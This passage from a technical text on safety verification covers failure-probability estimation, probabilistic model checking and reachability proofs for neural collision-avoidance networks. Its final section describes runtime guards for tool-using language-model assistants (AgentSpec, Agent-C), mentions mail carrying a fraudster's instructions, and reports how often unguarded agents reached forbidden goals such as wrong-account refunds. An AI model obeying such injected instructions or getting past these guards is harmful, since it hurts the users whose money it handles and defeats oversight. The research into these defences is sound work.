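*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. A failure was an image in which the network did not detect the runway. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the images, which varied only in the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. The probability model put most approach angles near the usual 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of half a degree, and gave more weight to short distances.

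Their method fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts whether the network will fail at any combination of angle and distance, and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the method chooses three new points to simulate:

- one where the surrogate is uncertain, to look for failures nobody has found;
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more accurately;
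- one drawn from the predicted failures, with likely conditions favoured.

After 333 rounds, the team had simulated 999 images, and the network had missed the runway in 571 of them. This 57% rate overstates the failure probability because the method was designed to find failures. To estimate the probability, the team used the surrogate to classify every point on a 500-by-500 grid and added up the probability of the points where it predicted failure. The estimate was $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$, and it had settled after just over 400 simulations. With plain sampling, 999 images would have contained about six failures, and an estimate with 10% relative error would have required about 17,000 images.

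Nobody knows the true value for the runway detector, so the team could check accuracy only on three artificial problems with known answers. Their method's relative error was below 1% on each. Standard methods that choose points without using earlier results gave errors between 17% and 58% on the first two problems, but one of them had an error of only 0.3% on the third.

The artificial problems also had only two inputs. Moss and colleagues suggest adding weather, time of day, roll angle and other runways, but each new input makes the space harder to cover. With 500 points per input, a grid for three inputs would have 125 million points. Their figure cannot be compared directly with $10^{-9}$ because it is the probability of missing the runway under given approach conditions, whereas $10^{-9}$ is a rate per flight hour for the aircraft with all its backups.

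### Systems that face a disturbance at every step

A landing image depends on two numbers, but a run with gusts or sensor errors at 200 successive moments has hundreds. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, handle such runs by choosing the disturbance one step at a time. A small neural network looks at the current state $s_t$ and supplies the proposal $q(x_t \mid s_t)$ for the next disturbance. The weight of a whole run is then

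$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $d$ is the real distribution of disturbances and $T$ is the number of steps. The probabilities of the system's own random behaviour appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The tester doesn't need to know them.

The network learns from a set of runs that gradually shifts towards likely failures. At first hardly any runs fail, so the method gives partial credit to runs that come close to failing. It then may replace each run in the set with a new one, and is more likely to do so if the new run has a higher weight. Finally, it trains the network to make the resulting runs more probable.

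Delecki and colleagues tried this on four simulated systems and compared it with three other methods. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs. The table gives the average relative error, ignoring its sign.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
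| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | $5.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | $6.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method also adapts its proposal to earlier runs, but uses the same proposal in every state. On the pendulum, which can fall to the left or to the right, it learned to push in only one direction. Its estimates were about half the true value, as expected if it missed one of two equally likely kinds of failure. They also varied very little between trials, so repeating the test would have made a tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

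The state-dependent proposal pushed the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning, so it found both kinds of fall. Plain sampling would need about 5 million runs to reduce the error on the pendulum to 10%, a hundred times as many as the team used.

The team measured its accuracy against failure probabilities estimated from 10 million plain runs per system. For the pendulum, those runs would contain about 196 failures, which gives the reference value a typical error of 7%. An average error of 6% therefore can't be distinguished from error in the reference. For a probability of $10^{-9}$, an equally precise reference would take nearly 200 billion runs. All four test systems fail at least 10,000 times as often as the aviation limit allows.

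### Computing the probability exactly

Sampling is unnecessary if the analyst can describe the system as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced, can state a requirement on such a chain. For example,

$$P_{\leq 10^{-8}}\bigl(\Diamond^{\leq 10}\, \text{none}\bigr)$$

means that the probability of reaching the state "none" within 10 steps is at most $10^{-8}$.

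Suppose that an aircraft has two flight-control channels and crashes if it loses both. Each channel fails with probability $q = 10^{-5}$ per hour, independently of the other, and the crew cannot repair one in flight. Every flight starts with both working. The hourly probabilities are approximately:

| Now | Both working in an hour | One working | None working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 0.99998 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
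| One working | 0 | 0.99999 | $10^{-5}$ |
| None working | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $x_k$ be the probability of losing both channels within $k$ hours, starting with both. With one channel left, the probability of losing it within $k$ hours is about $kq$. During the first of $k+1$ hours, the aircraft can lose both channels at once, with probability $q^2$, or lose one, with probability $2q$, and the other later. Otherwise it is still in its initial state with $k$ hours to go. Therefore

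$$x_{k+1} \approx q^2 + 2q \cdot kq + x_k = x_k + (2k+1)\,q^2.$$

Starting from $x_0 = 0$, this adds up the odd numbers, so

$$x_k \approx q^2\bigl(1 + 3 + \cdots + (2k-1)\bigr) = k^2 q^2.$$

For a 10-hour flight, the result is $100 \times 10^{-10} = 10^{-8}$, or an average of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Without the approximations, the total for the flight is $9.9991 \times 10^{-9}$, so the requirement is only just met.

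The average per hour is $kq^2$, which grows with exposure time. If a failed channel could go unnoticed for 1,000 flight hours, the average would be about $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the limit. Such hidden failures were a main reason for the 2024 rule change. When a catastrophe requires two failures and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA now limits the combined probability of the hidden failures to 1/1,000.

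The formula needs a time bound because an aircraft that flew forever without repairs would eventually lose both channels with probability 1.

A program can check a bounded formula by updating one number per state at each step, and an unbounded one by solving a set of linear equations. In both cases, computing a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about as much work as computing one of $10^{-3}$, whereas plain sampling would need a million times as many runs. The program must compute with enough precision, because one that stopped once its answers changed by less than $10^{-6}$ would accept almost any design.

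The amount of computation depends instead on the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of components, as in ordinary model checking. An F-16 simulator has continuous speeds and angles, so it has no finite list of states, and this method requires a simplified model.

### Random events and free choices

Some events can't sensibly be given a probability. After losing one channel, for example, the crew might continue to the destination or land within an hour at the nearest airport. The probability of disaster on the 10-hour flight is $100q^2$ if they always continue and about $28q^2$, or $2.8 \times 10^{-9}$, if they always divert. An analyst who doesn't want to guess how often crews divert can leave the choice open and require the design to keep the probability within the limit whatever they do. The tool then looks for the choices that make disaster most likely.

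*The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) analyzes how much computation such choices require for formulas of linear temporal logic, which differ from PCTL formulas. It considers the problem of checking whether a random system satisfies a formula with probability 1, which is a weaker requirement than every run satisfying it. A controller with a 50% chance of answering a request at each step could leave the request unanswered forever, but the probability of that is zero.

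| System | Time in the size of the system | Time in the length of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Random events only | Linear | Exponential |
| Random events and free choices | Quadratic | Doubly exponential |

If a system has only random events, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking. Computing the exact probability takes time polynomial in the size of the system and exponential in the size of the formula. If the system also has free choices, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm takes that long on some inputs.

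The difficulty comes from how automata read a run. In ordinary model checking, an automaton may guess that a request will never be answered, and the checker needs only one run on which the guess is right. With probabilities, the checker has to account for all possible futures, and a guess that is right in some of them is wrong in others. For systems with free choices, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore remove nearly all the guessing from the automaton. The automaton can already be exponentially larger than the formula, and removing the guesses can make it exponentially larger again. For systems with random events only, they avoid the second exponential increase by simplifying the formula and adjusting the system's probabilities together, one operator at a time.

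As in ordinary model checking, a huge model may still cause more trouble in practice than a short formula.

### Errors in the disturbance model

Every method in this section except direct testing takes its probabilities from a model of the disturbances. A small error in that model can cause a large error in the result, particularly for rare failures. Suppose an aircraft fails when a gust exceeds a certain strength, and gusts follow a bell curve. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the analyst assumed, the analyst could greatly underestimate the probability of a rare failure.

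| Gust needed for failure, in assumed standard deviations | Calculated probability | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.3 \times 10^{-2}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-2}$ | 1.5 |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 4.4 |
| 6 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 25 |

In the last row, the design appears to meet the aviation limit but exceeds it by a factor of 25. More simulation would not reveal the error, because the simulator draws its gusts from the same wrong curve.

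The width of a normal curve is easier to correct from data than the shape of its tail. The largest of 10,000 independent gust measurements will typically be a little under four standard deviations above the mean, so any probability given for a gust of six standard deviations depends on the assumption that the curve keeps the same form beyond the measurements.

Errors also build up over time. Suppose that in a 200-step run, like those of the F-16, each disturbance leading to a crash is 1% more likely than in the model. The modelled probability of the whole sequence is then too low by a factor of $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3. Gusts that arrive in clusters can cause larger errors if the model treats them as independent.

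Moss and colleagues warn that their failure probability depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches, and recommend learning that distribution from recorded flights. They also note that the simulator has to resemble reality. A tester could check this by flying some of the safe simulated approaches and comparing the network's output on real and simulated images.

With importance sampling, a tester can reuse old runs to try another disturbance model. The tester replaces $p(\mathbf{x})$ in the weights with the new distribution, which works as long as the old proposal covered the failures that now matter. If plausible distributions give estimates from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-7}$, the tester should report that range, since a single estimate with a narrow statistical margin would leave out most of the uncertainty.

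The FAA requires applicants to justify their data and assumptions. If they cannot validate an assumption that matters, they must make the analysis more conservative or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is wrong. Analysts usually have to assign a probability of 1 to weather and other conditions that the aircraft is designed to meet, unless the FAA's list of accepted values or sound data supports a lower one. An analyst who cannot defend any probability distribution can instead require the aircraft to stay safe under every disturbance within stated limits, which removes the probabilities from the specification.

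## Aircraft collision avoidance as a constraint on every reachable state

Two aircraft are in a near mid-air collision when they are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. The requirement that this never happens is

$$\Box\,\neg\bigl(r < 500 \,\wedge\, |h| < 100\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the horizontal distance and $h$ the difference in altitude, both in feet. A monitor can check a recorded flight one sample at a time, as it would a speed limit. The margin at each moment is the larger of $r - 500$ and $|h| - 100$, because either kind of separation is enough.

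It is harder to determine whether the requirement holds in every possible encounter. ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, issues an instruction called an advisory once a second, such as "climb" or "turn left". It selects each advisory using a large table of scores. Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers have proposed replacing the table with neural networks.

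In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied whether neural networks for collision avoidance keep aircraft apart. They built two simplified systems because some ACAS X systems were not public. VerticalCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS tells the pilot to turn. The VerticalCAS networks compress a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB, but they agree with the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time, so a proof that the table is safe would not cover the networks.

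### Forward and backward reachable sets

The forward reachable set contains every state that the system can reach from its starting states. If $R_0$ is the set of starting states, then $R_{t+1}$ contains every state that can follow a state in $R_t$ under some allowed disturbance. The system is safe if no $R_t$ overlaps the forbidden region $U$.

The backward reachable set starts from the unsafe states $U$. Let $B_0 = U$, and let $B_{k+1}$ contain every state from which some allowed disturbance leads into $B_k$ in one step. The system is safe if no $B_k$ contains a starting state.

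Suppose an intruder is 350 ft above our aircraft, the difference in altitude changes by at most 20 ft per second, and differences of less than 100 ft are forbidden. Calculating forward from the current state, we find that the difference after ten seconds is between 150 and 550 ft, which is outside the forbidden band. Calculating backward from the band, we find that only states with a difference of less than 300 ft can enter it within ten seconds, which excludes the current state.

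The two methods always agree when the sets are exact, but one may take much less work. Collision avoidance favours working backward, because the forbidden region is only 1,000 ft across and 200 ft high, whereas almost any distant encounter is a possible start.

A reach-avoid requirement adds a goal. Sogokon and colleagues write it in STL as

$$\Diamond_{[0,T]}\,\text{Target} \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,T]}\,\text{Safe}.$$

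They also describe a version with two sets, in which the system must enter one and avoid the other until it does. Unlike the formula, this version requires nothing after arrival. Suppose a delivery drone has five minutes to reach its landing pad and lands after three. If another drone passes too close a minute later, the flight violates the formula but satisfies the version with two sets. The "until" operator expresses this version as $\text{Safe}\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,T]}\,\text{Target}$.

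### Why no algorithm handles every system

An aircraft moves continuously, but its advisory can change abruptly once a second. Engineers call a system with both kinds of change a hybrid system. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved that no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether the system can reach a given state.

Reachability is undecidable even for some very simple systems. It is decidable for finite-state machines with ordinary clocks, but adding a single stopwatch, which can pause and keep its reading, makes it undecidable. So does adding a single variable that can run at either of two speeds.

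The proof shows that such a system can simulate a machine with two counters, which can carry out any computation. A clock stores the count $n$ as a reading of $1/2^n$, so adding one to the count means halving the reading. A variable that runs at two speeds, one twice the other, makes this possible. As with exact delays in metric temporal logic, undecidability then follows from Turing's result that the halting problem is undecidable.

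Henzinger and co-workers also found a large class of systems for which the question is decidable. In these systems, each variable changes at a rate between fixed limits and must be reset whenever those limits change. Aircraft don't belong to this class because an aircraft's position does not jump to a new value when its advisory changes.

The theorem means that any general method must sometimes run forever or give no answer, though it may still be possible to prove that a particular aircraft system is safe. Most tools therefore compute a set that is larger than the true set of reachable states.

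### Over-approximation in one line of arithmetic

Suppose that $x$ lies between 0 and 2, and a program has to find the range of $x - 0.5x$. The second term lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first, and the smallest from the largest:

$$[0,2] - [0,1] = [0-1,\; 2-0] = [-1, 2].$$

The true range is $[0,1]$, because $x - 0.5x$ equals $0.5x$. The calculation treats the two occurrences of $x$ as if they could take different values, so it includes the impossible case in which the first is 0 and the second is 2.

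The result $[-1,2]$ is an over-approximation. If values above 3 are forbidden, it proves the system safe, since even the enlarged range stays below 3. If values above 1.5 are forbidden, it raises a false alarm.

To prove that a system reaches a goal, we have to show that the whole over-approximation of its reachable states lies inside the goal. Partial overlap proves nothing, because the overlap may contain only states the system cannot reach.

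Splitting the input makes the result more accurate. With $x$ in $[0,1]$ the calculation gives $[-0.5,1]$, and with $x$ in $[1,2]$ it gives $[0,1.5]$, so together they give $[-0.5,1.5]$. With ten equal pieces the result is $[-0.1,1.1]$. Keeping $x$ as a symbol and simplifying before putting in numbers gives the exact answer without splitting.

These errors matter more when a calculation feeds its output back in. If each step replaces $x$ with $x - 0.5x$, the true range halves each time, while the naive range grows by half. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.002 wide and the naive range is about 115 wide.

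### What network verification can do now

The example is also a very small neural network. Many networks use neurons that compute $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0,z)$. If a network has two such neurons, $\text{relu}(x)$ and $\text{relu}(0.5x)$, and subtracts the second from the first, it computes $x - 0.5x$ for $x$ between 0 and 2.

If $z$ can be positive or negative, the neuron's output has a kink at zero. A verification tool can treat the two sides as separate cases, but 300 neurons could then produce up to $2^{300}$ combinations. The tool can instead enclose the kink between straight lines. For $z$ between −1 and 1, for example, the output lies between 0 and $0.5z + 0.5$. This is quick but includes some outputs the neuron can't produce. The best current tools start with the lines and split into cases only where the resulting bounds are too loose.

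Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was the first tool to make much progress on verifying collision avoidance networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU neurons. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 neurons, for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

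These networks are now a small part of a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu questions. α,β-CROWN, which ranked first of thirteen tools, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track (94%) by finding either a proof or a counterexample. It had also ranked first of seven tools the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

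The largest network in 2026 had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a question is. Difficulty also depends on how the network was trained and how wide a range of inputs the tool must cover, and some questions about the largest network allow only one pixel of an image to change. On six much smaller image classifiers, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

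Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and the winner did so once. When a tool reports a violation, it must supply the input that causes it, so anyone can check the result by running the network. Tools don't yet have to back up a claim of safety with a proof that another program could check, although the organisers want to require this eventually. Such proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which came second and whose developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

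Most of these questions concern a single use of the network. One of the original ACAS Xu properties is that the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property and still cause a collision by advising a turn back a few seconds later. A proof that the aircraft stay apart has to combine the network with a model of how both aircraft move.

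### Proving separation cell by cell

Julian and Kochenderfer did this by dividing the state space into small cells. For VerticalCAS, a state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of the aircraft carrying the system (the "ownship"), the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. They divided the relative altitude into 380 intervals, the vertical speed into 43 and the time into 40, which gives 653,600 cells. The altitude intervals are narrower near zero, where small errors matter most.

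They then used ReluVal, a tool that keeps inputs as symbols, to find which of the nine advisories each network could give somewhere in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.54 hours of processor time. If a network could give two advisories within a cell, they assumed it could give either one anywhere in the cell.

The next step is to calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. Suppose that in one cell the intruder is between 500 and 510 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 10 to 12 ft/s. The intruder flies level, and the advisory is to descend. If the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 ft/s², the ownship climbs between 3.9 and 5.9 ft in the next second, so the intruder is between 494.1 and 506.1 ft above it. The ownship's vertical speed is then between −2.2 and −0.2 ft/s.

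The method treats every cell that this region touches as fully reachable. If the cells are 10 ft high and 2 ft/s wide, the region touches four of them, so a range of 12 ft becomes 20 ft and a range of 2 ft/s becomes 4 ft/s.

Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the error with the same idea as simplifying $x - 0.5x$. If $v$ is the ownship's vertical speed, and $h'$ and $v'$ are the values a second later, then

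$$2h' + v' = 2h - v,$$

whatever the pilot's acceleration. Bounding this combination as well as $h'$ and $v'$ separately excludes pairs of altitude and speed that no single acceleration could produce.

The process starts with every cell in which the aircraft are 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation. At each step it also adds the cells at the highest and lowest altitudes, since an intruder could arrive from above or below with less warning. It stops when it reaches a near collision or when the set of reachable cells no longer changes.

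For VerticalCAS, the set of cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation and contained no near collision. Every further step would give the same set, so the proof covers all future time. The final set is an inductive invariant that the program found without anyone guessing a formula.

HorizontalCAS was harder because turning makes the equations nonlinear. Distance and bearing gave loose bounds, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained the networks on horizontal coordinates. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. The reachable set stopped changing after 115 seconds, with the aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart.

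They also tested how late the system could start to act. With one set of starting positions, they could prove safety if the intruder began outside a circle of radius 6,800 ft centred 4,800 ft ahead of the ownship, but not if the circle had a radius of 6,000 ft and was centred 4,000 ft ahead. How late the system can act matters when the ownship has to let one intruder come closer while avoiding another.

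### The assumptions that the proof needed

The original table allowed for an intruder that climbs, descends or turns, but the basic proofs assumed that the intruder flies straight and level. HorizontalCAS also fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed some of these assumptions.

| System | Relaxed assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
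| VerticalCAS | Pilot's acceleration up to 5 ft/s² outside the basic limits | Proved, with at least 101 ft of vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot's acceleration up to 6 ft/s² outside the basic limits | No proof |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot up to 3 seconds late | No proof until they blocked repeated reversals |
| HorizontalCAS | Slightly varying turn rates | No proof; retrained networks passed with variations of up to 0.2° per second |
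| HorizontalCAS | Intruder as fast as the ownship | No proof |
| HorizontalCAS | Position errors of up to 5% of the distance | No proof |

Allowing for a pilot who responds late exposed a fault in the networks' behaviour. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the current advisory is to descend, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship rises past the intruder, and the advisory changes to "climb". If the pilot now follows the earlier advisory to descend, the ownship crosses the intruder's altitude again. Preventing a second reversal of the advisory restored the proof.

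Position errors caused a similar problem, because in many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest the same remedy but do not report a proof that uses it. Allowing for these errors also made ReluVal about a hundred times slower.

The retrained HorizontalCAS networks passed because they issued advisories earlier and more often. As with needless braking, limiting unnecessary advisories takes a separate requirement.

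A failed proof does not show that the aircraft could collide. In the equal-speed case, over-approximation let the computed intruder come closer than a real one could. Julian and Kochenderfer could not tell from their method alone whether a failed proof was a false alarm, because that requires a counterexample.

### Working backward to real collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for counterexamples by working backward from near collisions. They used the 45 networks from the Reluplex study and a much wider range of conditions, with ownship speeds of 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds of 0 to 1,200 ft/s. But they assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect and the ownship followed every advisory immediately.

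Rounding the networks' inputs avoids the need to analyse their neurons. If positions are rounded to the nearest grid square, and speeds and headings to fixed steps, a network can receive only finitely many combinations of input values, and a computer can run it on each one. This works for a network of any size or design, provided that it has few input variables.

Bak and Tran divided the forbidden region into 1,267,200 parts, using steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. For each part, they computed which states could have led there a second earlier and kept those for which the networks gave the advisory needed to do so. They repeated this until no states remained or they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active.

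They usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed the starting state with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case the ownship was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. Such a system could prevent many collisions on average and still cause new ones.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a computer with 128 virtual processors. At speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found a case in which the aircraft collided while using the original networks, with the ownship flying at 964.1 ft/s.

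Bak and Tran's proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs. Rounding can change the advisory, so the original networks could still cause a collision at speeds above 1,000 ft/s. An engineer relying on the proof has to install the rounding step in the aircraft too. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, and at a closing speed of 2,000 ft/s two aircraft could pass through the forbidden region between checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

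They also ran random simulations for comparison. An average of 17 near collisions occurred per 1.5 million simulations of encounters at the same altitude, compared with 0.07 when the difference in altitude was changing. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, all the collisions had ownship speeds below 453 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 881.6 ft/s. A tester who relied on the simulations might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

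These results concern an early prototype and do not show that the ACAS Xu system in use today is unsafe. Forward over-approximation can prove a system safe but may not explain why a proof failed, whereas Bak and Tran's backward analysis produces encounters that an engineer can replay.

### The best that any controller could do

When a collision avoidance system fails, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can be used to determine whether a better one could have succeeded. It treats the encounter as a game between a controller, chosen to keep the aircraft apart, and a disturbance, chosen to bring them together. The disturbance here includes the intruder's manoeuvres.

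Let $\ell(s)$ be the margin in state $s$, positive outside the forbidden region and negative inside it. The value $V(s,t)$ is the smallest margin that will occur between time $t$ and the end of the encounter if both sides play as well as possible. It satisfies

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Bigl\{0,\ \max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f(s,u,d)\Bigr\} = 0,$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state for control $u$ and disturbance $d$. At the end of the encounter, $V$ equals $\ell$, and a computer works backward from there.

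The maximum over $u$ and minimum over $d$ select the best control and the worst disturbance. The minimum with zero ensures that a later increase in separation cannot cancel an earlier near collision. Some controller can guarantee safety from a state if $V$ is positive there, but none can if $V$ is negative. When $V$ is positive, the solution also shows which control to use.

When the car brakes at $b$ for a stationary obstacle and the margin is the gap $d$, the solution is $V = d - v^2/(2b)$, so $V \geq 0$ is the stopping-distance rule from earlier. At 20 m/s with $b = 6$ m/s² and a gap of 40 m, $V$ is about 6.7 m.

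Most problems have no such formula, so a computer stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 points in each dimension, three dimensions need a million cells and six need

$$100^6 = 10^{12}.$$

At 8 bytes per cell, a grid with 100 cells per dimension takes 8 MB in three dimensions and 8 TB in six. Three dimensions are enough for two aircraft at the same altitude and fixed speeds. Adding the difference in altitude and both speeds makes six. The grid also introduces numerical errors, so the boundary of the set computed on it is not automatically a safe over-approximation.

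### Learned solutions and their guarantees

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaced the grid with a neural network that represents $V$. The network was trained on randomly chosen states and times and penalised wherever it failed to satisfy the equation. The memory it needs depends on how complicated $V$ is rather than the number of grid cells. Bansal and Tomlin used it for a nine-dimensional collision avoidance problem with three vehicles, for which a grid of 100 points per dimension would have $10^{18}$ cells.

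Even when its average training error is small, the network may classify an unsafe state as safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct for this by accepting a state as safe only if its learned value is above a threshold greater than zero. They choose the threshold by simulating runs from random states.

The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the zero-failure formula from the aircraft example applies, so about 30,000 random starting states without a failure give 95% confidence that at most one in 10,000 accepted states is unsafe. This fraction describes the sampled states rather than real flights, so failures could be much more common in service if aircraft often pass through the small unsafe part.

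*Certified Approximate Reachability* (2025) aims for a guarantee that covers every state. It uses a solver to bound how far the network is from satisfying the equation anywhere in the region of interest, then converts this into a bound on the error in the reachable set. If the solver finds a point where the error is too large, the method adds that point to the training data and tries again. This produces a proof, but such solvers slow down sharply as the network and the number of dimensions grow.

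Another approach is to learn an invariant instead of the exact value of $V$. The 2026 competition included a set of such problems, cersyve, based on nine control tasks with two to six dimensions. The tool must prove, for every state within the given bounds, that a learned region contains no forbidden state and that the system cannot leave it. If the proof succeeds, the guarantee holds regardless of how accurately the network was trained, although a region that is too small will exclude many safe states. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, including the control policy and the equations of motion.

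## Rules for an assistant that acts through software tools

Some language-model assistants can act through software tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as "read mail" and "pay bill", and a program called the runtime carries out the tool calls that the model writes. Suppose an assistant reads a household's mail and pays its bills. A run is the sequence of the assistant's tool calls and their results. The disturbances are the user's requests and the incoming mail, which may contain a fraudster's instructions to the assistant. The model's output is also partly random, so the same mail can lead to different runs.

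| Rule | Type | What decides compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds 500 dollars. | State constraint | The amount in one call |
| The user confirms every payment before the assistant makes it. | Order of events | The call and the earlier confirmations |
| The assistant reverses a disputed payment within 24 hours. | Deadline | The time since each dispute |
| Fewer than one task in a million leaks private data. | Failure probability | The chance of a leak over all tasks |
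| No permitted sequence of tool calls ends in an unapproved transfer. | Reachability | Every sequence that the tools allow |

A program can compare an amount with 500 dollars exactly, but there is no exact test for "private", so the fourth rule needs a human or machine judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

### Stopping a call before it runs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for rules like the payment limit. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. One of the paper's examples pauses any transfer to someone outside the family until the user approves it. A rule for the payment limit would check the amount before each payment and stop the call if the amount exceeds 500 dollars. Because the check comes before the call, it prevents violations as well as reporting them. A rule can also respond by carrying out a fixed action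 or making the model reconsider.

A limit on each payment does not stop the assistant from paying a 1,200-dollar bill in three payments of 400 dollars. A rule against that needs a running total of payments, which the runtime can add to the state.

Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote one rule for each category. The agent tried to run a program 422 times. In two categories, its programs did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs in the other categories, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six to be harmless.

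In a second test, a simulated household robot received hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It carried out up to 79% of the tasks in a category without the rules and none with them, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk, so the results provide little evidence about hazards that nobody has listed.

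### Confirmation before payment

With the operator O from the BMW example, which means "at some time in the past", one might write the second rule as

$$\Box(\text{pay} \Rightarrow \mathrm{O}\,\text{confirm}).$$

This formula is too weak, because one confirmation in January would permit every payment for the rest of the year. The confirmation has to match the payment:

$$\Box\bigl(\text{pay}(i) \Rightarrow \mathrm{O}\,\text{confirm}(i)\bigr),$$

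where $i$ identifies one payment, including the payee and the amount. A further rule must prevent the assistant from making payment $i$ twice.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules of this kind. Agent-C keeps a record of all tool calls and their results. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the record would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different call. With commercial models, whose word probabilities aren't all available, it has to reject the whole call and ask again.

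The team tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with another language model playing the customer. They added a tool that records the customer's approval where the policy requires it. In 17 extra tasks for each business, the customer tried to get something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. The table gives the results for the shop. In DynaGuard, a second language model reads the policy in English and judges each call.

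| Model | Guard | Ordinary tasks within the rules | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Forbidden goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
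| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

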